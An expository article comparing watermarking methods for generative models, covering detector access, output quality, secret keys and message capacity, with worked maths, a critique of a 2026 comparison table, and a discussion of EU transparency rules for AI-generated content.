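# Watermarks for Generative Models Compared: Detector Access, Output Quality, Secret Keys and Message Length

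## What generative-model watermarks are for, and five ways to make them

A generative model is an AI system that produces new material, such as pictures, text or sound. A watermark is a hidden signal that lets someone show later which model made a piece of material, or whose model a company is running. The technique descends from the hidden ownership marks in digital photographs, music and film. Li, Wang and Barni (2021) explain in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* that it carries over to neural networks because a large network has far more adjustable numbers, called weights, than its task needs. Many settings of the weights work about equally well, so a developer can pick one that also carries information.

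### Two jobs

In early September 2026 a picture spread on X that seemed to show the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, with Jeffrey Epstein. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that the earliest versions contained an invisible watermark pointing to Google's AI tools. Tracing an output to its source in this way is the first use of a watermark. A fact-checker needs a copy of the file and a working detector, but doesn't need to know who requested the picture or to query the model. Since October 2026 anyone can run this kind of check on a public Google website. Novak (2026) points out in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* that the site recognises only material from the tools of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, so a negative result doesn't prove that a photograph is real.

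The second job is proving that somebody else's running model is a copy of yours. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) considers a company that trains models for paying customers and fears that a customer will share or resell one in breach of the licence. If a stranger opens an online service that performs suspiciously like the company's product, the company cannot inspect the service's weights, and good performance doesn't prove copying, since an honest competitor might have trained an equally good model. But the company can send the service a set of odd inputs for which it trained its own model to give specific wrong answers. If an unrelated model's answers to such inputs are effectively random, a model with ten possible answers per input would match 20 planted ones by luck once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

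Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. Planted answers leave no trace in a picture that is already circulating, so they could not have helped with the Merz image. A marked picture on the stranger's website would not show that anyone had copied the model, because the stranger could say they had bought the picture from the company's own service. The company would have to link the mark to the suspect model, for instance by ordering new pictures from it and finding the mark in them.

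Researchers distinguish between marking a model's outputs and proving who owns the model. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) warn against confusing watermarks on outputs with watermarks on weights. A survey by Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, also separates identifying the model that generated an output from proving ownership. It sorts methods by the evidence they use: a source inferred after the fact, a characteristic behaviour that the right queries bring out, or a mark that the developer embedded on purpose. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes the same distinction for language models, where a developer can trace text by nudging the model towards a pseudorandom subset of words and later counting how many of them a text contains, but can recognise a stolen model by planting a secret input-output pair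 in its weights.

Still, one mark can sometimes serve both purposes. In *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs*, Fei, Xia and colleagues (2023) consider an insider or a hacker who copies an image generator outright. The owner cannot inspect the copy and sees only the pictures it makes, through a paid service or on social media. They therefore train the generator to put the owner's bits in every picture it produces, so a stolen copy does the same. Tracing can also identify which customer made a picture, not just which model. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) distinguish detection ("Is it generated by my model?") from identification ("Who generated this image?"), where the provider gives each customer a separately marked copy and reads the customer's number from the picture.

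### Models and measures

Much of the research on watermarking networks began with classifiers. A classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" for a photograph, and a single label leaves almost no room for a hidden message. A generator returns a new picture with so much variable detail that, as Fei and colleagues observe, it can carry many bits.

Most current image generators are diffusion models. During training the developer takes real pictures and adds random noise in small steps. After $t$ steps a picture $x_0$ has become

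$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0, so that the picture fades and the noise takes over. The network learns to estimate $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and uses those estimates to clean it up step by step. One common procedure, DDIM sampling, adds no fresh randomness on the way, so the same starting noise and the same prompt give the same picture. It also runs approximately in reverse. Starting from a finished picture, one can estimate the noise it grew from, an operation known as inversion. Wen and colleagues found the estimate good enough for their purposes even when they withheld the text prompt.

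Latent diffusion models, of which Stable Diffusion is the best known, do all this on a compressed representation of the picture, which takes much less computation. A separate network called the latent decoder then turns the finished representation into a full-size image. A developer can therefore watermark pictures by changing the starting noise, the decoder or other parts of the process.

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of marked items it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of unmarked items it flags. Loosening the threshold raises both, so a true-positive rate means little without the matching false-positive rate. The best detector Fernandez and colleagues knew of that works without a watermark catches half of all generated images while wrongly flagging about one real image in a hundred. At those rates, a platform that receives a billion images a day would wrongly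 flag about ten million of them to find half of the fakes. Individual false flags can matter too. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector had marked five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not, and Google updated the tool.

Papers report detection rates at very different false-positive rates. Wen and colleagues mainly report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. Fernandez and colleagues use false-positive rates of one in a million or lower, which is at least ten thousand times stricter. The headline detection rates from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

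Some marks say only "present" or "absent", and the literature calls them zero-bit. A multi-bit mark carries a message, such as a customer number, and the natural measure of how well it comes through is the bit error rate, the share of message bits that the detector reads wrongly. The message also supplies a test for presence. If the bits read from an unmarked picture behave like coin tosses, the chance that at least $\tau$ of $k$ bits agree with the owner's message by accident is

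$$\mathrm{FPR}(\tau) = \sum_{j=\tau}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, 2^{-k}.$$

With the 48-bit messages that Fernandez and colleagues use, a picture must match in at least 41 places to keep false positives below one in a million. If the provider gives each of 1,000 customers a different message, an unmarked picture has 1,000 chances to match one, and the requirement rises to 44. For a 100-bit message, Fei and colleagues calculate a threshold of 74. They also calculate that the detector must read about 90% of the bits correctly to miss no more than one marked picture in a million at that threshold. A bit error rate of a few per cent therefore doesn't stop the detector from showing that a watermark is present, although it may stop it from reading a customer's number exactly.

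This calculation assumes that the bits read from ordinary pictures behave like fair, independent coin tosses. Fernandez and colleagues found that the bits from their reading network were biased and correlated with one another, so they had to add a correcting transformation before they could rely on the formula. A quoted false-positive rate of one in a billion is usually extrapolated from an assumption like this rather than measured on billions of pictures.

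Evaluators usually measure image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They pass a set of generated images and a reference set through an image-recognition network, summarise each set's features by their mean and covariance, and compute the distance between the two summaries. A lower FID is better. Because FID compares sets rather than individual images, it can stay the same even when every image changes, so Fernandez and colleagues also compare each marked image with its unmarked version. For a classifier, quality instead means accuracy on the original task.

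### Five methods

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) introduced weight embedding, the oldest of the five methods, in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*. They saw researchers sharing trained models on public websites, expected app stores for models to follow, and wanted to protect the owners' rights. Their method adds a term to the training objective so that multiplying one layer's weights by a secret matrix yields a chosen string of bits. The owner reads the string back by multiplying the suspect model's weights by the same matrix. This is white-box detection because it requires access to the suspect model's weights.

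Adi and colleagues followed in 2018 with the method from the reselling example, which plants wrong answers to special inputs called triggers. Security researchers already knew this technique as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model, but here the owner uses it to mark the model. To detect the mark, which is zero-bit, the owner sends the triggers to the suspect service and checks the answers, a procedure called trigger-query detection in the rest of this comparison.

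*BlackMarks* (Chen, Darvish Rouhani and Koushanfar, 2019) tries to convey a longer message using only a classifier's answers. It sorts the possible labels into two groups, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. It then alters a series of images and fine-tunes the model until its answers to them, read in order, spell out the owner's signature. To check a suspect service, the owner queries it with the same images and claims the model as a copy if the decoded signature has no bit errors.

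All three groups built their methods for classifiers and tested them on image classification. Uchida and colleagues expected their framework to work in other kinds of network, and Chen and colleagues thought theirs would generalise easily to other data, but neither group tested its method on a generator. The other two methods, both from 2023, were developed for diffusion models and the problem of tracing pictures.

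Tree-Ring watermarking, developed by Wen and colleagues at the University of Maryland, is designed for a company that sells pictures through an online interface and wants to recognise them later, even after a user has cropped, blurred or rotated them to escape detection. The company draws a pattern of rings into the Fourier transform of the starting noise, which describes the noise as a sum of waves, and then generates the picture as usual. To check a picture, it runs the generation process in reverse to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings in the estimate's Fourier transform. The method needs no training and doesn't change the model's weights.

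The open-source release of Stable Diffusion added its watermark to each picture in a separate step after generation, so anyone could turn it off by disabling one line of code. Stable Signature, by Fernandez and colleagues at Meta AI, Inria and Sorbonne University, addresses this weakness by fine-tuning the latent decoder so that every picture it produces carries a fixed string of bits. The fine-tuning takes about a minute on a single graphics processor. A second network, the extractor, reads the string from the finished picture. The person checking doesn't need the model's weights or have to query the model, so this is output-only detection, which some papers call "box-free".

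Ownership disputes have expanded beyond the classifiers of 2017 and, according to *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), now involve diffusion models, vision-language models, and the small add-on modules that users trade to adapt a larger model. This is one reason comparisons include classifier-era methods alongside watermarks for image generators.

### Wang's five requirements

One such comparison appeared in May 2026. Wang (2026), in *Dynamics-Level Watermarking of Flow Matching Models with Random Codes*, lists five properties that a watermark for a generative model should have:

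- *Model-level embedding.* The mark sits in the model itself, so that it persists across different outputs and nobody can get rid of it by skipping a processing step after generation.
- *Black-box verifiability.* Detection requires only the ability to query the model, without its weights, its training data or the generation pipeline.
- *Quality preservation.* The marked model's outputs are statistically indistinguishable from those of an unmarked model, with no visible artifacts and no loss of fidelity.
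- *Keyed security.* Detecting the mark and recovering the message both require a secret key. An attacker without the key can do no better than chance at recovering the message.
- *Multi-bit capacity.* The mark can carry a message of several bits, for uses such as naming the owner, numbering versions or finding out which customer leaked a copy.

Some of these definitions are stricter than their short names suggest. An unchanged FID, for example, is far from enough to show that two sets of outputs are statistically indistinguishable. Li and colleagues use "black-box" for a verifier who feeds chosen inputs to a model and looks at the answers, and Wang also assumes a model that can be queried. Both assume more access than the fact-checker with the Merz picture had.

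Wang grades the five methods against these properties as follows.

| Method | Model-level | Black-box | Quality | Keyed | Multi-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | Yes/No: **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stable Signature | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Weight embedding | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Backdoor marks | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| BlackMarks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | Yes |

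Tree-Ring has the only "no" in the table's model-level column. Each cell can be checked against the paper that introduced the method, and there are reasons to do so. In the introduction, Wang groups Stable Signature with Tree-Ring as "not model-level", arguing that removing a post-processing step eliminates the mark, but the table lists Stable Signature as model-level. The caption refers to existing watermarking methods for generative models, but three of the five rows describe work on classifiers. It is unclear what "yes" or "no" means in the quality column for those rows, because the original experiments measured label accuracy and involved no generated images.

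Wang's original table has a sixth row for the paper's own method, which marks flow matching models, close relatives of diffusion models. It is the only row with a "yes" in every column. This doesn't make the other cells wrong, but it makes the choice of columns important. The most conspicuous absence is robustness, the ability of a mark to survive changes to the model or its outputs. Uchida and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both list robustness as a requirement, and Li and colleagues treat it as one of three competing demands, along with capacity and fidelity. Wang mentions fragility as a fault of weight embedding but leaves tests of the new method against compression and fine-tuning to future work. On the evidence in the paper, the sixth row would not have had a clear "yes" for robustness.

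The table has no column for forgery either, which makes an unmarked item pass as marked. Adi and colleagues require protection against forgery and against removal, which makes a marked item pass as unmarked. They also require that an attacker who knows how the scheme works cannot prepare a key in advance that would "prove" ownership of models the attacker has never seen.

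## Where the mark sits: weights, behaviour or sampling noise

The first property on Wang's list, model-level embedding, requires the mark to sit in the model itself. That wording is loose, because a working image generator includes both the weights and the code that draws the starting noise, runs the denoising steps and saves the file. Under a more exact test, a mark is model-level if it still works when someone copies all of the model's weights and runs them on their own computer, using any software they like and without the owner's help.

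The copier in this test does not change the weights, so the test does not show whether a mark survives further training. "Works" means the owner could find the mark if given the access the method's detector needs. A thief may refuse that access, but refusing does not remove the mark.

| Method | Where the mark sits | Does it work in copied weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Stamp on finished pictures | Separate code that runs after generation | No |
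| Tree-Ring | The starting noise, which the operator draws | No |
| Stable Signature | The weights of the latent decoder | Yes, if the copier keeps that decoder |
| Weight embedding | The weights of one chosen layer | Yes |
| Backdoor marks | Learned answers to triggers | Yes |
| BlackMarks | Learned answers to a series of altered images | Yes |

These results agree with Wang's model-level column, except for the condition on Stable Signature. The stamp fails because the code that applies it is separate from the weights, so the copier can leave it out. Backdoor marks and BlackMarks pass because a classifier's answer to a given input depends only on the input and the weights, so an exact copy gives the same planted answers. No single layer contains these marks, so they can be said to sit in the model's behaviour, but that behaviour comes from the weights and is copied with them.

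### Weight embedding

Uchida and colleagues put their message into a convolutional layer, which slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across its input. If the layer has $L$ filters, each covering $S \times S$ positions and $D$ input channels, the owner first averages the filters position by position into a single vector $w$ with $M = S \times S \times D$ entries. In the main experiment, the layer had 64 filters of 576 weights each, so $w$ had 576 entries, and the message was 256 bits long.

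The averaging is there because the order of the filters is arbitrary. A thief could shuffle them, rearrange the next layer to match, and have a network that computes exactly what it did before. The average is the same in any order. (It doesn't help if the thief shuffles the filters of the *previous* layer, since that reorders the entries of $w$.)

Next the owner draws a matrix $X$ with one row for each of the $T$ message bits and one column for each entry of $w$. This matrix never changes. To read bit $j$, the owner multiplies row $j$ by $w$ and looks at the sign:

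$$b_j = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_i X_{ji} w_i \ge 0, \quad \text{otherwise } b_j = 0.$$

Uchida and colleagues compared three kinds of matrix $X$. Tying each bit to one entry of $w$, or to the difference between two entries, made the message harder to embed and visibly distorted the layer's weight distribution. Filling $X$ with random numbers from a normal distribution worked much better, because each bit then depends a little on every entry of $w$.

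An untrained or unmarked layer would give random bits, so the owner has to steer the signs during training. Ordinary training minimises a cost $E_0$ that measures mistakes on the original task. Weight embedding adds a penalty:

$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \lambda E_R(w), \qquad E_R(w) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} \big[ b_j \log y_j + (1-b_j)\log(1-y_j) \big],$$

where $y_j = \sigma\big(\sum_i X_{ji} w_i\big)$ and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty is the cross-entropy that developers normally use to train a classifier with two possible answers. It is small when every $y_j$ is close to the bit the owner wants. Here, though, the usual roles are reversed. $X$, which would normally be what the classifier learns, stays fixed, and training adjusts its input $w$. The experiments set $\lambda$ to 0.01.

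A toy layer with two filters of three weights each shows the arithmetic. If the filters are $(0.5, -0.3, 0.2)$ and $(-0.1, 0.1, 0.6)$, their average is $w = (0.2, -0.1, 0.4)$. The owner wants to embed the message 10 and has drawn

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the start $Xw = (-0.4,\ 0.1)$, which decodes to 01, so both bits are wrong. The values of $y$ are 0.401 and 0.525, and the penalty is 1.657. Its gradient with respect to $w$ is $X^{\top}(y-b) = (-1.124, -0.672, 1.124)$. A step of size 0.2 in the opposite direction gives $w = (0.425, 0.034, 0.175)$. Now $Xw = (0.318, -0.215)$, which decodes to 10 as intended, and the penalty has fallen to 1.138. More steps would move the two numbers further from zero, so the weights could shift more before a bit flips. The example leaves out $E_0$. In a real network, training has to find weights that suit both the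 original task and the watermark.

Editing the weights after training is simpler than embedding the message during training, but it can make the network less accurate. Uchida and colleagues took a trained classifier that mislabelled 8.04% of its test images and looked for weights that carried the message but stayed as close as possible to the trained ones. With a light penalty for wrong bits, about a third of the bits still came out wrong. A penalty ten times heavier got every bit right but raised the error to 10.57%. The edit ignores how the weights affect accuracy, whereas training with the penalty can find one of a large network's many good settings that also carries the message.

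Uchida and colleagues also embedded messages by fine-tuning a network that was already trained, which would let a company give each customer a copy with its own message. They also did this without labelled data, using the original network's predictions as training targets. They envisioned a platform that would mark models on behalf of their owners.

### Stable Signature

A message in the averaged filters of one layer can't be read from an image. Stable Signature also changes weights, but so that every image the model generates contains the message. Fernandez and colleagues train the extractor before changing the image generator.

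The extractor learns together with a temporary partner, an encoder that hides messages in ordinary photographs. The encoder receives a photograph $x_o$ and a random 48-bit message, and produces a faint pattern $\delta$ to add to it:

$$x_w = x_o + \alpha\,\delta,$$

with $\alpha = 0.3$. The training software then crops or resizes many of the marked photographs, compresses about half of them as JPEG files, and passes them to the extractor, which tries to recover the message. A cross-entropy loss of the same form as in weight embedding penalises wrong bits. Training both networks takes about a day on eight graphics processors. Fernandez and colleagues then throw the encoder away. Since no user will ever see its pictures, they don't need to make its patterns invisible, and dropping that demand improved the accuracy of the recovered bits.

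At this stage the extractor still gives the biased and correlated bits that would spoil the false-positive calculation. The correction is a standard operation called whitening. Fernandez and colleagues run the extractor on 10,000 unmarked photographs and compute the mean $\mu$ of its raw outputs and their covariance matrix, which they factor as $U \Lambda U^{\top}$. They then attach a final layer that turns each raw output $v$ into

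$$\Lambda^{-1/2} U^{\top}(v - \mu).$$

On those photographs the new outputs have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation. This makes them close to fair, independent coin tosses but doesn't guarantee independence, because uncorrelated numbers can still depend on one another.

Only now does the image generator come in. Besides the latent decoder, latent diffusion models come with an image encoder, which does the reverse and compresses a picture into a latent representation $z$. Fernandez and colleagues choose one message $m$ and make a copy of the decoder to fine-tune. Each training photograph goes through the image encoder, and both decoders reconstruct it. The frozen extractor reads the picture from the new decoder, and the loss has two parts:

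$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_m + \lambda_i \mathcal{L}_i.$$

The message loss $\mathcal{L}_m$ is the cross-entropy between the extracted bits and $m$. The perceptual loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ measures how different the two reconstructions would look to a person, and penalises changes in busy textures less than changes in smooth areas. The weight $\lambda_i$ sets the balance between the two losses. Fine-tuning the decoder takes a minute and uses at most 400 pictures, in 100 iterations of four.

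The training pictures are real photographs, but the decoder receives the same kind of latent representation when the model generates a picture, so it adds the message there too, whatever the prompt. The rest of the model is unchanged. Each new message needs another minute of fine-tuning, but the same extractor, which takes more compute to train, works for all of them.

Anyone who copies the complete model also copies the fine-tuned decoder, so the copy still marks its images. There is no separate marking step to leave out, so the description of the method as "not model-level" in Wang's introduction is wrong, and the "yes" in Wang's table is more accurate.

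Stable Signature's mark sits in the weights, but that doesn't mean the method is mainly for proving ownership. Fernandez's doctoral thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), covers it in the part on tracing generated content. A technique for marking the weights of large transformers, the type of network behind most language models, is in a separate part on monitoring models.

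### Tree-Ring

Tree-Ring puts its pattern in the starting noise of each picture, so the model's weights are identical to those of an unmarked model. A thief who copies the weights and starts from ordinary random noise gets unmarked pictures, without having to attack the watermark or even know that the original company used one.

*CSGuard* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes diffusion watermarks that modify the model's weights from those that work through the latent representation during generation, and it places Tree-Ring in the second group. *AquaLoRA* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that watermarks in the second group require the model's owner to control how users sample from it, typically by keeping the model behind an online interface. Users who hold the weights can choose their own sampling procedure, and the watermark then stops working.

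Tree-Ring marks the operator more than the model. Two companies that run the same public model could each use their own rings, which would distinguish their pictures even though the weights were identical. A thief could even add their own rings to pictures from a stolen model. These are not defects in the setting Wen and colleagues designed the method for, where the company never hands over the model. There, the company can change its pattern, or put the same pattern on a newer model, without training anything. But Tree-Ring can't show that a stranger's service runs on stolen weights, so Wang's "no" for it in the model-level column is correct.

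### Models with replaceable parts

In the test so far, the copier runs the whole model unchanged. But latent diffusion models are easy to modify, because they consist of separate networks that exchange data in a fixed format. The denoising network, usually a U-Net, composes the picture, and the latent decoder only converts the result to pixels. Anyone who has another decoder for the same latent format can swap it in, which removes the mark if it is in the original decoder.

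Feng and colleagues point out that a thief can remove a decoder mark by swapping in a clean decoder, especially where one is publicly available. The swap works particularly well against Stable Signature. Its fine-tuning doesn't affect the diffusion process, so the latent representations still suit the original decoder. The perceptual loss also keeps the marked decoder's pictures close to the original's, so the thief loses no quality by switching back.

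How serious this is depends on who has a clean decoder. Fernandez and colleagues discuss a related attack that relies on the original image encoder and decoder. They call the attacker's access to these a strong assumption, since the owner doesn't need to distribute the original generator. That is reasonable for a company that trained every part itself and has released only marked copies, because a thief would have to train a new decoder or try to train the mark out of the old one. It is much less reasonable for a model built from public parts. Fernandez and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on private data in their experiments, but they took the image encoder and decoder from an earlier public project and note that open-source alternatives use the same ones, so an attacker could download the clean decoder for a model like theirs.

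The obvious response is to put the mark in a part of the model that the thief needs to keep. AquaLoRA, which Feng and colleagues developed at the University of Science and Technology of China and Nanyang Technological University, puts it in the U-Net. They want to protect customised versions of Stable Diffusion, which enthusiasts train to draw a particular style or character and then share or sell. The customisation makes such a model worth stealing, and it sits largely in the U-Net, so a thief who swaps in a clean U-Net loses most of it.

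In the first of the method's two stages, Feng and colleagues train a secret encoder that turns a message into a pattern $\Delta z$ in the latent representation, and a network that recovers the message from the finished picture. The pattern depends on the message but not on the picture, because a U-Net learns a constant pattern more easily than one that varies between pictures.

In the second stage they teach the U-Net to produce that pattern by itself. Ordinary fine-tuning on a collection of captioned pictures would also drag the model towards the style of those pictures. They therefore use the original U-Net, $\epsilon_{\text{orig}}$, as the teacher, and train the marked one, $\epsilon_{\theta}$, to minimise the average of

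$$\Big\| \epsilon_{\theta}\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(z_0+\Delta z) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon\big) - \epsilon_{\text{orig}}\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon\big) \Big\|^2,$$

where $z_0$ is the latent representation of a training picture. (Both networks also receive the time step and the text prompt.) The marked network has to respond to a representation that contains the pattern exactly as the original responds to the same representation without it. When it generates, it should then produce what the original would have produced, shifted by $\Delta z$.

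Feng and colleagues change the weights with a low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a compact update made by multiplying two thin matrices $A$ and $B$. They insert a diagonal matrix $S$ between the two, so that the update is $\Delta W = A S B$, and the message determines the entries of $S$. To issue a copy with a new customer number, the owner computes a new $S$ and adds the resulting update to the model's weights, without further training. The update is then part of the weights rather than a separate file that a user could decline to load.

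AquaLoRA puts its mark in the U-Net and is designed to keep it there even if someone copies the weights and replaces the decoder. This protects the model only if the copier wants that particular U-Net, because the underlying Stable Diffusion model can be downloaded without the mark.

The same reasoning would apply if a developer used weight embedding in an image generator. Replacing the decoder would remove a message embedded in one of its layers, but not one embedded in the U-Net. The owner therefore has to consider which weights hold the mark and how easily somebody could get a substitute for them.

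Another way to watermark the whole generator is to mark every picture in its training set, so that the model learns the mark. Feng and colleagues consider this infeasible for large diffusion models because the training sets are so big. Fernandez and colleagues add that every new message would require retraining the model.

### European rules on open-weight models

The problem is most pressing for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because every user is in the position of the copier in the test. The European Union's AI Act now requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated pictures, audio, video and text, but it places the duty on providers of AI systems, the products built around a model, rather than on providers of models as such. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, a law firm's briefing,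 gives 2 December 2026 as the date for generative systems that were already on the market.

A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The European Commission has judged the code adequate for that purpose and says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. An early version would have committed open-weight developers to something close to the copied-weights test. In *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025) proposed that signatories who release open-weight models "will implement structural marking techniques encoded in the weights during model training". They acknowledge in the glossary that anyone who downloads the model also receives the marking key, at least implicitly, which limits how secure the mark can be.

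That measure was absent from the second draft, which the European Commission (2026) released in March, and from the final text released in June, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). The final code encourages developers of generative models to watermark at the model level, but defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary. Signatories must normally forbid users to remove the marks in a file's metadata, the descriptive data stored alongside the content. For systems and models under open-source licences, a note in the documentation is enough.

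Bontcheva and colleagues use "model watermarking" for any watermark added during generation rather than afterwards. Tree-Ring fits that description, although its mark doesn't carry over when someone copies the model's weights.

In July, the European Commission (2026) set out who has to comply in non-binding guidelines. Open-source systems that generate content must mark it, just as other systems must. The provider of an open-source model that isn't itself a system has no such duty. A developer can therefore publish unmarked weights and leave the marking to the companies that build products on them. If those companies add their watermark after generation, the weights they run contain no mark.

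## What access the detector needs

According to Wang, four of the five methods are black-box verifiable, all except weight embedding. In engineering, a black box is a device you can study only by giving it inputs and observing its outputs. Watermarking researchers use the term for at least four different arrangements, and a method can work under one and fail under the others.

### What researchers mean by "black-box"

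Black-box detection usually means trigger-query detection. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a pirate who runs a stolen model as an online service that returns only predictions and confidence scores. The owner has to gather evidence through the same interface as any customer. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) assumes even less access. The owner of a language model sends prompts and sees only the final text, without word probabilities or the operator's system prompt.

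Fei and colleagues keep output-only detection apart from this, because the verifier neither knows nor chooses the input that produced the picture.

Other detectors query parts of the model that customers cannot access. Wang's own detector sends random points to the function that steers the model's noise towards a picture, but an image service returns only the finished picture. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Diffusion Models via the Watermark Diffusion Process*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2023) read their mark through similar calls to a diffusion model's noise-predicting network, a setting they describe as white-box.

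"Black-box" can describe how a watermark is embedded rather than how it is detected. The method in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) generates several candidate images and uses a secret key to choose which one to return, so it needs no access to the generator's internals.

Sorting the five methods by what the person checking must have gives this picture:

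| Method | What the checker needs | Kind of detection | Wang's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | A picture, the ring pattern and the weights of the model that made the picture | From a picture, but only by running the model | Yes |
| Stable Signature | A picture, the extractor and the owner's bits | Output-only | Yes |
| Weight embedding | The suspect model's weights and the secret matrix | White-box | No |
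| Backdoor marks | The triggers, their labels and a service that answers them | Trigger-query | Yes |
| BlackMarks | The altered images, the grouping of labels and a service that answers them | Trigger-query | Yes |

Tree-Ring is the only entry that doesn't fit Wang's definition. The backdoor marks entry is right for classifiers, but whether it is right for generators depends on what input the generator accepts.

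### Planting and counting wrong answers

Adi and colleagues took 100 abstract images that belonged to none of the classifier's categories and assigned each a random label, such as "automobile". During training, they added two of these trigger images, with their assigned labels, to every batch of ordinary pictures, which worked better than adding four or eight. The owner can do this from the start of training or by continuing to train a finished model. Either way, the marked models gave the assigned label for all 100 triggers.

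To check a suspect service, the owner submits the 100 images and counts how many answers match the labels. Adi and colleagues ran the same test on unmarked models. A model that sorts pictures into ten categories matched 7% of the labels, and one with 100 categories matched 1%, about what guessing would give.

For the ten-category model, an unrelated classifier has a one-in-ten chance of matching each random label. It should therefore match about 10 of the 100, with a standard deviation of 3. The chance of at least $\tau$ matches is

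$$P(X \ge \tau) = \sum_{j=\tau}^{100} \binom{100}{j}\, 0.1^{\,j}\; 0.9^{\,100-j}.$$

| Matches out of 100 | Chance that an unrelated ten-class model does as well |
|---|---|
| 21 or more | about 1 in 1,200 |
| 28 or more | about 1 in 2.9 million |
| 33 or more | about 1 in 3 billion |

28 matches are enough to bring the chance of a false accusation below one in a million. An owner who checks 1,000 services has 1,000 chances to accuse someone wrongly, and so needs 33 matches to keep the overall risk below one in a million. With 100 categories, an unrelated model is much less likely to match by chance, and 9 matches are enough for a single service.

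This calculation holds even if the unrelated model doesn't answer at random. A model that calls every abstract picture a bird will still match about ten labels, because the owner drew the labels at random. But the owner must have fixed them before seeing the suspect model's answers. Otherwise anyone could query a stranger's model, record its answers and present the list as planted triggers. Adi and colleagues guard against this by having the owner publish a sealed record of the triggers in advance.

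Their formal rule for declaring a match requires far more than 28 matches. The suspect must give the planted answer to nearly all the triggers, missing no larger a share than the model gets wrong on its ordinary task. For a classifier that is right 94% of the time, that means about 94 matches out of 100. An owner who only wants to rule out chance could accept far fewer, which would help if a copy had lost some of its planted answers.

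The owner needs only a service that accepts pictures and returns a label, without access to weights or confidence scores. For a classifier, this easily meets Wang's definition.

### Triggers in image and text generators

One wrong label is weak evidence, so Adi and colleagues use a hundred. A text-to-image model can produce a whole picture in response to a single trigger, which is stronger evidence. In *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) train Stable Diffusion to respond to the prompt "[V]" with an image they chose, such as a QR code that leads to a set address. The model's owner can then type "[V]" into a suspect service and try to scan the result.

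They plant the pair by fine-tuning the model to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\Big[\eta_t\,\big\|x_\theta^t(\alpha_t\tilde{x}+\sigma_t\epsilon,\ \tilde{c})-\tilde{x}\big\|_2^2\Big]+\lambda\,\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_1 .$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the QR code and $\tilde{c}$ the trigger prompt. The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the mix of picture and noise at step $t$, and $\eta_t$ sets how much each step counts. The network $x_\theta^t$ estimates the clean picture, so the first term trains it to recover the QR code from noise whenever the prompt is "[V]". The second term penalises changes in the weights $\theta$ from their original values $\hat\theta$.

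Without the second term, the model soon loses its ability to draw detailed pictures for other prompts. If $\lambda$ is too large, the weights barely change and the trigger produces a meaningless pattern that no phone can scan. Zhao and colleagues got a scannable code with $\lambda = 10^{-3}$. The fine-tuning took 15 minutes on four graphics processors and used none of the model's original training data. A developer could therefore give every copy its own picture as a serial number.

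The wording of the trigger also affects the model's ordinary pictures. When Zhao and colleagues used "[V]" alone, prompts that combined it with other words still gave normal pictures. Training on "a photo of [V]", which contains common words, made the model's ordinary pictures worse. As another safeguard, one version of the method in *Watermarking Diffusion Model* (2023) produces the mark only if the trigger is at a set position in the prompt.

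The owner of a language model can check for a watermark by sending prompts and reading the replies. In *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), the owner sends a trigger prompt and checks whether the reply begins with a planted text. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, warn that changes to the model, or to the instructions the operator adds to each prompt, can easily disrupt such secret pairs of triggers and replies. They spread the owner's signature over many natural questions with two possible answers, and use an error-correcting code to recover it when some replies are unclear.

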